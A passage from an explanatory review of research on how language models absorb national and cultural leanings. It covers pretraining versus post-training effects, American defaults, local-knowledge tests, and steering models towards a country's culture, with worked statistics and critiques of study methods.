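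A drop of 26 points is large even with 29 questions, but Sarvam-M may not have lost that much knowledge of Indian manners. Its score of 35% is about what guessing among three answers would give, yet it got 79% on the questions about Indian culture. Training could, for example, have made it less likely to label any behaviour unacceptable, which would lower its score without removing knowledge. Counting how often it gave each answer would help to test this.

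### Opinions and writing suggestions

The Indian models did no better on values. Agarwal and colleagues took 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans gave clearly different answers, and compared each model's spread of answers with both countries'. They measured which country a model leaned towards as

(similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

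The score is +1 if the model matches India exactly, −1 if it matches the United States exactly and 0 if it is equally close to both. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral. Nanda and Krutrim-2 also leaned American, while the other three Indian models were close to neutral. None of the Indian models leaned clearly towards India when the questions were in English. When everything was in Hindi, AryaBhatta and Gajendra leaned towards India, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

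One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. About 30% of Indians called it very good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which is closer to the American responses than the Indian ones but much more one-sided than either. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will tend to resemble whichever country has more people choosing that answer. The score can therefore reflect a model's overconfidence as well as its opinions.

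On the Inglehart–Welzel map of national values, every Indian model given the standard prompts was further from India than the United States is. Telling the models to answer as an average person from India moved the general models about 20% closer to India but the Indian ones only about 6%. The map uses ten questions, so one unusual answer can shift a model's position a long way.

To test whether this matters in use, the researchers asked 115 people in India to write short texts about a favourite food, a favourite festival and a public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. One group wrote alone. The other three got suggestions as they typed, from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an added instruction that the user was Indian.

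In 92% of cases, Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a food or public figure was not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, however, it suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom.

With the added instruction, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian. The model had learned about Indian foods and celebrities but didn't default to an Indian user without it, much as GPT-4o had learned about green Japanese pumpkins. Sarvam-M's descriptions were still generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

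The finished texts differed very little between groups. On a scale where 1 means identical, texts written with GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.559 to those that Indians wrote alone. The figure was 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 when the instruction was added. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how similar two unaided texts are. The study also compares Sarvam-M with GPT-4o rather than with Mistral, so it doesn't show whether the Indian training made the suggestions more or less Indian.

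### Language, facts and values

The Portuguese and Estonian reports mostly measured different things from the Indian study, so their findings conflict less than they first seem to. AMALIA's largest gain was in writing European Portuguese, and EstLLM gained more in grammar than in trivia. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test how well the Indian models write Hindi. The models' developers may well have improved that, as the Portuguese and Estonian teams did for their own languages.

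A modest amount of local text can be enough to teach a model the language, because every page contains examples of it. Recipes, court rulings and football reports from Portugal all use European Portuguese grammar and spelling, so the model sees the same patterns millions of times. A fact about a minor Portuguese poet may appear on only two or three pages, which is probably too few for the model to learn it. Even after training on all the Estonian text, EstLLM answered fewer than half of the trivia questions correctly.

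Values are even harder, since a national corpus contains writing by people who disagree. A little Chinese state media was enough to change a model's answers, but those articles all supported the same government. An ordinary collection of Indian newspapers and websites includes arguments for and against most policies, so there's less reason to expect it to push a model towards one answer. The Portuguese and Estonian teams didn't test values, and their models might have done as badly as the Indian ones.

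### Training stage and lost English

The stage of training probably explains part of the difference in factual knowledge. EstLLM was trained on about 9 billion tokens of Estonian during continued pretraining. Agarwal and colleagues describe most of the Indian models as fine-tuned, often on far less data than their base models were trained on. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions and answers can teach a model to reply in Hindi, but those questions and answers won't contain many facts about India. The Indian results are therefore stronger evidence against that kind of fine-tuning than against local pretraining text.

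Krutrim-2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because an Indian company appears to have pretrained it from scratch and the opinions in its answers still leaned towards the United States. That could be because most of its pretraining text was Western, or because of its post-training. The study didn't include a version trained without the Indian text, so it can't show whether that text helped.

Several of the Indian models also lost knowledge of the United States, which looks like ordinary forgetting. Their loss of knowledge about India may have the same cause. Llama 2 and Mistral probably learned much of what they know about India from English text, such as encyclopaedia articles and Indian newspapers. If training on Hindi damages what a model learned in English, it can remove facts about India too. This is plausible because the Estonian-only version of Llama lost almost 15 points on English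 general knowledge. If so, a developer of an Indian model should include English text about India in the replay, rather than using English replay only to preserve the model's English skills.

The language of the questions also matters. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates a model's general skill in a language from its access to local knowledge. It covers roughly 80 models, including versions adapted to Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish. Models were more skilled in English, but nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language. English questions could therefore miss some of what an Indian model has learned. When Agarwal and colleagues put the questions in Hindi, the average gap between the United States and India shrank only from 16 points to 14, and scores fell for both countries. Those raw scores combine the effects of access to Indian facts and skill in Hindi, so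 they don't measure either one separately.

### Native and translated text

Translated text can teach a model a language without teaching it much about the country where people speak it. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages. A Hindi translation of an English example about planning a Thanksgiving dinner would give the model practice in Hindi while teaching it about the United States.

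*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) uses the term "region-embedded" for knowledge that a model can usually learn only from native-language or specialised regional sources. Its examples include folk practices, traditional instruments and local historical figures. Translated American text won't supply these. In the Estonian trials, the national corpus gave better trivia scores than web collections about twice its size. This result fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the corpora also differed in quality and subject.

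PLaMo 2's developers found that translated text did not harm their model's knowledge of Japan, so developers needn't avoid it. Translated text can help a model with grammar, reasoning and following instructions, but paying for translation is no substitute for digitising local newspapers, archives and books.

Translated tests can also make a national model look more knowledgeable about its country than it is. AMALIA's rise on MMLU, from 52.7 to 58.8, shows that it got better at answering American academic questions in Portuguese. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups, and the ranking of models on it differs considerably from their ranking on an English-centred test. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 68% right and GPT-5.5 got 55%. The question writers deliberately favoured questions that were difficult for models, so scores would be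 higher on typical local questions, but even the largest general models still lack some local knowledge.

A clearer experiment would train several copies of one base model on equal amounts of native or translated text, with and without replay. It would then give every copy the same post-training and test its language, its local knowledge, the country it assumes by default and its values. The Estonian team has already done part of this, and models the size of theirs are cheap enough for a university to train.

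The Thomson team's work suggests that such an experiment should also vary the post-training. Before adding any professional documents, the team edited Qwen's parameters and used pairs of answers to politically sensitive questions to train it to prefer those that followed a public set of principles. These changes raised its score on a test of political neutrality from 51.5 to 85.3 without any new pretraining text.

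## Comparing models before and after post-training

If post-training alone can change a model's political answers that much, a chat model's national leanings may have little to do with its pretraining text. Researchers can check this when a developer publishes both a base model and its chat version. Both share the same pretraining text, so a leaning found only in the chat model probably comes from post-training.

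It isn't certain, because base models aren't trained to answer questions, and a test can miss a leaning that they have.

### Seven pairs of models

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three pairs came from Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two unnamed countries, then filled in the names with every pairing of eight countries, 28 in all. In one account, one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace, and the other shoots it down. For each account, the model had to choose which country acted more justifiably. The accounts were in English, French or Chinese.

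The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks China over the other country. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China.

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Bladon and Bent asked each question with the countries in both orders and averaged the scores. Suppose a model has a real preference of 0.5 for China, but its score also shifts by 1 towards whichever country comes first. It will score +1.5 when China comes first and −0.5 when China comes second, and the average of the two is the real preference of 0.5.

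They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should then pick the other country. If it picks China both times, it may just be choosing the more familiar name. The main results use only the 31 accounts for which the preference reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations. With a 50% cut-off, 75 accounts qualified and the effects kept the same direction.

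These are the results for the Chinese models in English:

| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the GLM row.)

Raising e to the power of a score gives the odds. For Qwen's base model, the odds of picking China were e^−0.15, or 0.86 to 1, which is a 46% chance. For its chat model, they were e^2.91, or about 18 to 1, which is a 95% chance. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21.

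After post-training, the three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Except for GLM, the base models had scored between −0.73 and −0.15. Bladon and Bent call these scores near neutral, but that understates the lower end, where −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China.

Post-training strengthened preferences between countries in six of the seven model families but weakened them in GLM, whose base model already had strong preferences. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's published "base" model had already seen instruction-style data, so they leave it out of their claim about base models.

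### Does the shift follow the developer?

Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's region: Western models against China, and Chinese models other than Yi towards it. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

2 × (7 + 1) ÷ 2⁷ = 0.125

That is weak evidence. A t-test, which also counts the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But GLM, one of the six models that fit the pattern, has a doubtful starting point. Without it, five of the remaining six models fit, and the first test gives p = 0.22. The evidence that post-training changed Qwen is much stronger than the evidence that models generally come to favour their developers' side. Qwen is also the only one of the four Chinese chat models that clearly favoured China.

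Mistral's chat model, which is French, did not consistently favour France either. It scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French. These scores are shaky, because in English the model assigned only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

Qwen's preference is more robust. When the researchers told it to be as neutral as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so its preference doesn't depend only on facts about China.

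A user might notice this preference much less, however. When the researchers had Qwen explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its score at the moment of choice was only +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Its actual choices split almost evenly, because it usually picked whichever country came second. On the other hand, the accounts had to work for any pair of countries, so they left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese models' preferences may be strongest.

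### What a neutral base model can hide

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score is very weak evidence of its leanings. Formatting also affected the results for Yi's chat model, which often opens its answer with a bracket. Until the researchers allowed for this, the model seemed to have moved towards China rather than away from it. The Qwen comparison is the cleanest, since both versions gave at least 99% of their probability to the permitted answers. Even for Qwen, post-training might have brought out a leaning that the base model already had.

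Their own results contain a sign of such leanings. All seven base models were more favourable to China when the account was in Chinese than when it was in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. Post-training can't explain this, except perhaps in the doubtful GLM model. The wording of the prompts might explain it, because another model translated the accounts into the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. But a base model can react to that style only if it has learned what such writing tends to contain.

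Five of the seven chat models also became more favourable to China in Chinese, while Qwen fell from +2.91 to +1.92. On average, switching to Chinese did not have a distinguishably larger effect on the chat models than on the base models. The difference between languages that Waight and colleagues found in commercial models could therefore come partly from pretraining.

There is a similar dispute about left–right politics. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Rozado that chat models lean left while their base models are comparatively neutral. But in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions. They used 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare, from European websites that help voters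 choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each. The base model's leanings were weaker and less consistent, and it could easily have appeared neutral in a smaller test.

The researchers also classified documents from the training data. Across eight policy issues, the positions in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus correlated at 0.92 with the base model's answers, and those in the fine-tuning data correlated at 0.96 with the fine-tuned model's. We can't tell from these figures which stage caused the leaning, because both sets of data leaned the same way on every issue. Political documents were rarer in the fine-tuning data but more one-sided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the pretraining corpus. American spelling and vocabulary also dominate both kinds of data. When the data from both stages lean the same way, post-training may simply strengthen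 a leaning the model acquired in pretraining.

### Which part of post-training matters

Developers seldom publish copies of a model from between the stages of post-training, so Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which stage moved Qwen, or whether Alibaba intended the change. Tulu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1, does have such copies. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had the 70-billion-parameter versions answer survey questions as people from 12 countries, given a short description of each person. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do:

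| Stage | Spread relative to people | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After fine-tuning on instructions | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers with almost no gain in accuracy, and the later training stages didn't restore that spread. Some of the base model's extra variation is probably noise, since its answers varied more than people's. But of the 16 models in the study, the base model came closest to the real distribution of answers. The assistant's answers therefore lacked some of the country differences and minority opinions that the base model had learned.

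*Value Drifts* (2025) also finds that fine-tuning does the most to set a model's values. Preference training with widely used datasets changed those values little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values, but it could change them when the two kinds of answer differed clearly. The cultural effect of post-training also varies by model. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less willing.

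### How state media and post-training can both matter

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Yet in Waight and colleagues' experiment, training on a few thousand articles scripted by the Chinese government made a model's answers more favourable to China. These findings are compatible. Bladon and Bent varied the post-training but not the pretraining text, and Waight and colleagues varied the training text but not the fine-tuning, so neither study rules out the cause found by the other.

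The two experiments also asked different kinds of questions. The state-media experiment used open questions about Chinese politics, the subject of the scripted articles, and a small change in tone could decide which answer counted as more favourable. Bladon and Bent asked about invented disputes and allowed only two answers. An article praising the National People's Congress gives a model no information about who was right in an airspace incident. A base model may also treat a multiple-choice question as part of an exam and continue it in that style, even if it could imitate a state newspaper convincingly.

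On this account, pretraining determines which views a model can express, and post-training makes some of them more likely. In an invented example, a base model gives the official Chinese view of an event 20% of the time, and post-training multiplies the odds of that view by 20. The odds rise from 0.25 to 5, so the chat model gives the official view 83% of the time. If the pretraining text had contained much less state media and the base model gave that view only 1% of the time, the same post-training would raise it to just 17%. Both stages have a large effect, and the size of each effect depends on the other stage.

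To measure both effects, researchers could pretrain one model with state media and one without, post-train each in two ways, and ask all four resulting models both kinds of question.

### How much culture the training data contains

Post-training can also favour some views or customs just by leaving others out. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural content in 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. They included facts about a culture, social norms, preferences, stereotypes, and mentions of things such as local food and holidays. Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, tagged each sample for cultural content, subject, place and, in post-training data, task. A separate program identified the language.

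| Dataset | Stage | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training for reasoning | 0.8% |

The share is far lower after pretraining, though it doesn't fall at every step. One reason is that maths makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and 89% of those from OpenThoughts. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

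The method probably exaggerates the decline. The tagger processed whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the post-training data, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. The cultural tags are also unreliable. On English samples, the tagger's agreement with the majority of human reviewers was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more (0.32), though they agreed much more about places.

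Post-training data can have a high share of cultural content. In the Aya Dataset, for which volunteers around the world wrote instructions in their own languages, the share was 68% of samples.

Sahu and colleagues then tested two ways to use the tags, with versions of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. First, they took a version that was already fine-tuned and trained it further on only the cultural examples from a translated version of Dolci. Second, they fine-tuned the base model on all the examples, with and without the tags. They removed the tags from half the prompts but put them at the start of the answers, so that the model would learn to work out the tags for itself. These are the changes in percentage points:

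| Test | Further training on cultural examples | Adding tags to all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Maths (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Selecting the cultural examples brought almost no gain and lowered the maths score by 5 points. The tags worked much better, but they didn't improve everyday knowledge. Like the source labels on regional news, they seem to help a model use what it has already learned more than they teach it new facts.

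### Preference training with local judges

Carefully written cultural data did better than filtered data. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and rated answers to them from 1 to 10. The researchers trained four chat models to prefer the best-rated answer to each question over the worst-rated one. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture, each asked in the local language. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

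| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some cultural knowledge before preference training can help. Mistral, which started low, fits this conclusion, but Llama also started low and gained the most on Chinese and Japanese culture. Llama may have had more cultural knowledge than its initial answers showed.

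The training had little effect on general scores. Llama stayed at about 69% on an English general-knowledge test and fell from 55.5% to 55.2% on a Chinese one. Preference training on a few hundred or a few thousand questions changes a model far less than continued pretraining does, which limits how much it can harm or improve the model.

A comparison in Japanese illustrates that limit. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 on Japanese culture, while Swallow's version, with continued pretraining and fine-tuning on Japanese text, scored 5.69. Preference training then raised the Swallow model's score to 6.01. The first gain was much larger, though not all of it can come from pretraining, because Swallow's fine-tuning was also in Japanese. Still, 757 training questions could hardly have taught the model as much about Japan as a large Japanese corpus.

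### The reach of pretraining data

Choosing pretraining data by country therefore most clearly affects local knowledge, which later training can bring out but can't easily replace. Later training can more easily change the data's effect on opinions. A developer could balance the pretraining text between countries and still end up with a one-sided assistant. Qwen's base model, for example, is nearly neutral, but its chat model is strongly pro-China. Post-training could also hide a leaning from the pretraining text, and that leaning might return when a user switches language or another developer fine-tunes the model.

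Small trials of pretraining mixtures usually stop at the base model, because post-training every trial model would add to the cost. Testing base models is a reasonable way to measure whether extra Kenyan text has taught a model more about Kenya. To find out whether that text also changes the advice Kenyans receive, developers would have to give the trial models the same post-training and test the finished assistants.

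## Testing what models assume and what they know

When a finished assistant gives a Turkish user an American answer, the model may never have learned the Turkish one, or it may know it and have assumed the wrong country. Researchers can separate these cases by asking the same question with no country named, with the country named, and in more than one language:

| No country named | Country named, in English | Country named, in the local language | Most likely problem |
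|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The default |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Weak skill in the local language |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Knowledge that is hard to reach in English |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A fact that is missing or hard to recall |

In the two-factor formula, naming the country brings the first factor, P(c | question), close to 1, so any remaining errors should come mostly from the second factor, local knowledge.

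### How much naming the country helps

Veselovsky and colleagues built a test from pairs of options, one American and one from another country. One question asks which name is most likely to be the user's, Bill or Sergey. They asked the questions in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali, with and without a sentence saying where the user lives. Their explicit–implicit localization gap is

P(right answer | English, country named) − P(right answer | local language, no country named)

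The gap was 37 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B but 20 for the 70B version, and 35 for Gemma 2 9B but 22 for the 27B version. The largest gap was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. Some of that gap could come from the model's weak Bengali rather than a wrong default, because the two halves of the formula use different languages.

Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 55% to 62% of the time when the language was its only clue, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It chose the local option 86% to 91% of the time when the prompt named the country, so it clearly had the knowledge.

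When the question was in English and named no country, Gemma picked the American option only 60% of the time. This may be because English speakers live in many countries, so the language of the question doesn't show where the user is.

The language of a prompt has a clearer effect on longer answers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five models 20 requests for advice in six languages, with no cultural clues in the requests. They translated the answers into English and had another model label the cultural context of each one. The label usually matched the original language. A model may therefore give advice with an Indian slant to a user who writes in Hindi, even if it still guesses badly about an Indian user's city.

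### Defaults between and within languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues used open questions instead of pairs of options. They translated 44 questions into 12 languages and collected the right answers for 49 places. They then measured how much more often models gave American answers than expected from coincidence. This excess, called the global default, averaged 24 percentage points and ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

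A response counts as American if it includes the American answer, even as one item in a list. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. This does little harm when, for example, a Korean user asks for the international dialling code and gets the Korean, American and Japanese codes. The more harmful cases were less common. In 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced the local one, and in another 8.7% the model favoured an answer that the United States shares with only some of the language's countries.

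For the local default within a language, the researchers calculate a score for each country:

country's share of the model's matching answers ÷ country's share of the correct answers in the dataset

In a made-up example, Mexico accounts for 5% of the correct Spanish answers but 7% of the model's, so it scores 1.4. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

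A country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in its number of speakers. This logarithmic relationship explained 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for a linear one. Population is probably a proxy for how much text a country produces. The models under-represented the Congo, which has tens of millions of French speakers but produces far less French text than France.

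Smaller countries still get some matches, because real models often list several answers and neighbouring countries often share an answer. The pattern is therefore less sharp than in the emergency-number example, where the country with the most text would supply every answer.

Post-training seems to encourage such lists. In every family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, the post-trained models gave American answers more often than their base models did. They also tended to spread their other answers more evenly among the countries where a language is spoken. The families in which post-training most increased the number of answers also had the largest increases in American answers, with a correlation of 0.95. The rise in the American default could therefore come largely from models adding the United States to a list.

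The researchers then repeated the questions with the country named. Among the more accurate models, those that made fewer mistakes had a larger share of American answers among those mistakes. The evidence that models default to American answers even when the country is named is weaker than it seems, because under the judging instructions any mention of the American answer counted, even as a comparison.

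### Inferring the country without using it

Users often reveal where they live without saying so. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a French shop's website or a local phone number. The user then asked about a picture, for example what temperature it showed. The researchers checked whether the model could name the country and whether it answered in that country's units.

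With one clue, the best models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones chose the right units almost as often as they named the right country. The models had both pieces of information but often didn't combine them unprompted.

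When given no clues about the user's country, the models usually declined to guess it. When they did guess, they most often said the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units. The two-factor formula allows for this, because a model could give the United States a probability of 40% and spread the other 60% over countries that use the metric system. Metric would then be the more likely system even though the United States is the most likely country. Asking a model to guess the user's country is therefore a poor substitute for testing its answers.

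Counting words in the training text can also mislead us about a model's defaults. Miao and colleagues searched large web corpora and found that about 70% of the units for speed were imperial, yet the models preferred metric. The corpora weren't necessarily the ones these models were trained on, but a model's default need not be the most common term.

### How better English can hide local knowledge

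A model might answer questions about Greece better in English than in Greek because it learned about Greece mainly from English text. *The Masked Advantage* tests another explanation, that the model knows more in Greek but is worse at understanding Greek questions.

The study compares 79 models in 13 languages on general questions and on questions about local culture. It estimates each model's ability with a Rasch model, a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others:

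log-odds of a right answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

A model gets a separate ability score for each language and type of question. The researchers then calculate

access advantage = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

For Bengali and Greek, the average difference was −0.26 on local questions and −0.95 on general ones, which gives an access advantage of about 0.7. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Greek would be 28% for a general question and 44% for a local one. The gap on the local question is much smaller than the model's weaker Greek would suggest, but raw accuracy hides this advantage because the model would still do better in English.

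The access advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. It was usually also visible in the raw scores of the strongest commercial models, which have a smaller language penalty. The advantage in Chinese was about twice as large for models from Chinese developers as for other models.

Translation may explain some of this advantage. The general questions came from an English test that others had translated, while the researchers translated the local questions into English from local sources. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the local ones, and both increase the apparent advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations, but a good translation can still lose a familiar name or phrase. The models' training text could also have included some of the original exam questions.

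The study also tested five models that developers had adapted to one language. The last column compares each model's access advantage with the average for general models in the same language:

| Model | Language | Local language minus English, local questions | Access advantage | Compared with general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri | Greek | +0.39 | 0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi | Greek | +0.48 | 0.94 | +0.44 |
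| Bielik-Minitron | Polish | +0.75 | 1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.14 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 | Arabic | +0.31 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

All five models did better on local questions in the local language than in English. The researchers conclude that adaptation added cultural knowledge for Greek and Polish, but mostly language skill for Persian and Arabic. These scores can't establish that, because they only compare each model's results in the local language with its results in English. If adaptation made a model worse in English, as it did for the Estonian-only version of Llama, the model could score higher in the local language than in English without having gained any knowledge. Testing each model before adaptation as well would show whether its knowledge had improved.

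The local questions begin by naming the country, so they test what a model can recall about that country rather than what it assumes when no country is named. They are also multiple-choice, which can overstate what a model can do. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports a gap between models' ability to choose the right option about Igbo customs and their ability to write a good answer.

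### Steering a model's internal signals

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers as the model reads the text, instead of changing the text itself as a prompt does. Veselovsky and colleagues copied activations from a run with the country named into a run without it. In Gemma 2 9B, this began to produce the local answer at around layer 23.

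They then built a steering vector for each country:

v = average activations with the country named − average activations without it

While the model writes its answer, the researchers add α × v to one layer's activations, where α sets the strength. With two options, steering might only teach the model to avoid the American one, so they also tested questions with five options from five countries:

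| Country | Language alone | With steering | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 53% | 84% |

Steering helped everywhere, but naming the country helped much more. The steering results use the best layer and strength for each country, so they probably overstate how well it works. More surprisingly, a vector made only from questions about names also improved answers about cities and customs. The model seems to have a fairly general signal for a country, not just a separate link for each fact.

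In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to particular countries. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. Using 4,334 statements about 22 countries, they measured how much each feature's strength revealed about which country a statement described. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil. Russia's distinctive features were mostly about sanctions and international relations, while France's included French cooking.

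The researchers averaged the selected features for each country and compared these profiles with Gemma 2 9B's answers to 24 open-ended requests, such as a poem about a lighthouse. When the requests named no country, 33% of the responses were closest to the United States and 27% to the United Kingdom. This suggests an Anglophone default, but the requests were in English, and the method matches every response to a country, even an explanation of gravity.

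For steering, they used the difference between one country's profile and the average of the others. Two language models judged the steered answers more faithful to the culture than answers to prompts that named the country in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. Combining steering with naming the country beat naming the country alone in 55% of comparisons.

Steering looks better in these results than in Veselovsky and colleagues', partly because the tests measure different things. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, while a judge can prefer a story with more local detail. The method also favoured steering, because for each country the researchers compared the prompt with the weakest steering setting that beat its cultural score.

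The benefit varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where naming the country in the prompt won 11 and combining the two helped. *YaPO* (2026) reports more stable results from trained vectors, including for cultures that share a language. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector can have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

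### Stereotypes and misplaced local detail

Naming a country in a request can make answers both more accurate and more clichéd. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 responses to each of 24 open-ended requests. When the request named the country, the responses were more alike in every model tested, though only slightly in GPT-4o. GPT-4o, used as the judge, also rated them more stereotypical.

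Steering Gemma kept more of the variety and produced fewer stereotypes in every language except French. But it sometimes produced answers from a neighbouring culture. When Gemma was steered towards Turkey and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When steered towards Bangladesh, it described a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India.

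Many assistants receive the user's location automatically, and this can add local detail that nobody asked for. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 requests that had nothing to do with location, along with each of 193 countries in turn. They supplied the country in a short user profile, in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or in both. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the supplied location:

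| Model | Profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

In one case, Llama had to write a sentence containing certain vowel sounds. The profile it was given listed the location as Kyrgyzstan, and Llama wrote about the residents of Bishkek and a rug market.

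Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04%. Col and Chan describe Llama's highest rate, 31.7%, as 793 times the baseline. The percentage is more informative because an ordinary answer seldom mentions one particular country out of 193. The system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local references. The profile had no such instruction and had a larger effect in four of the five models.

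Some of these references are harmless. An Australian who asks for the plot of an action film may be happy with a chase through Sydney. But a user whose answers about phonetics mention rug markets will reasonably feel stereotyped. Leaving the location blank doesn't fully fix the problem, since Llama sometimes treated the placeholder "Unknown" as a real place and wrote about "the kingdom of Unknown". Fine-tuning on neutral answers made almost no difference to Llama and made the problem worse in Qwen.

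### When a prompt can replace retraining

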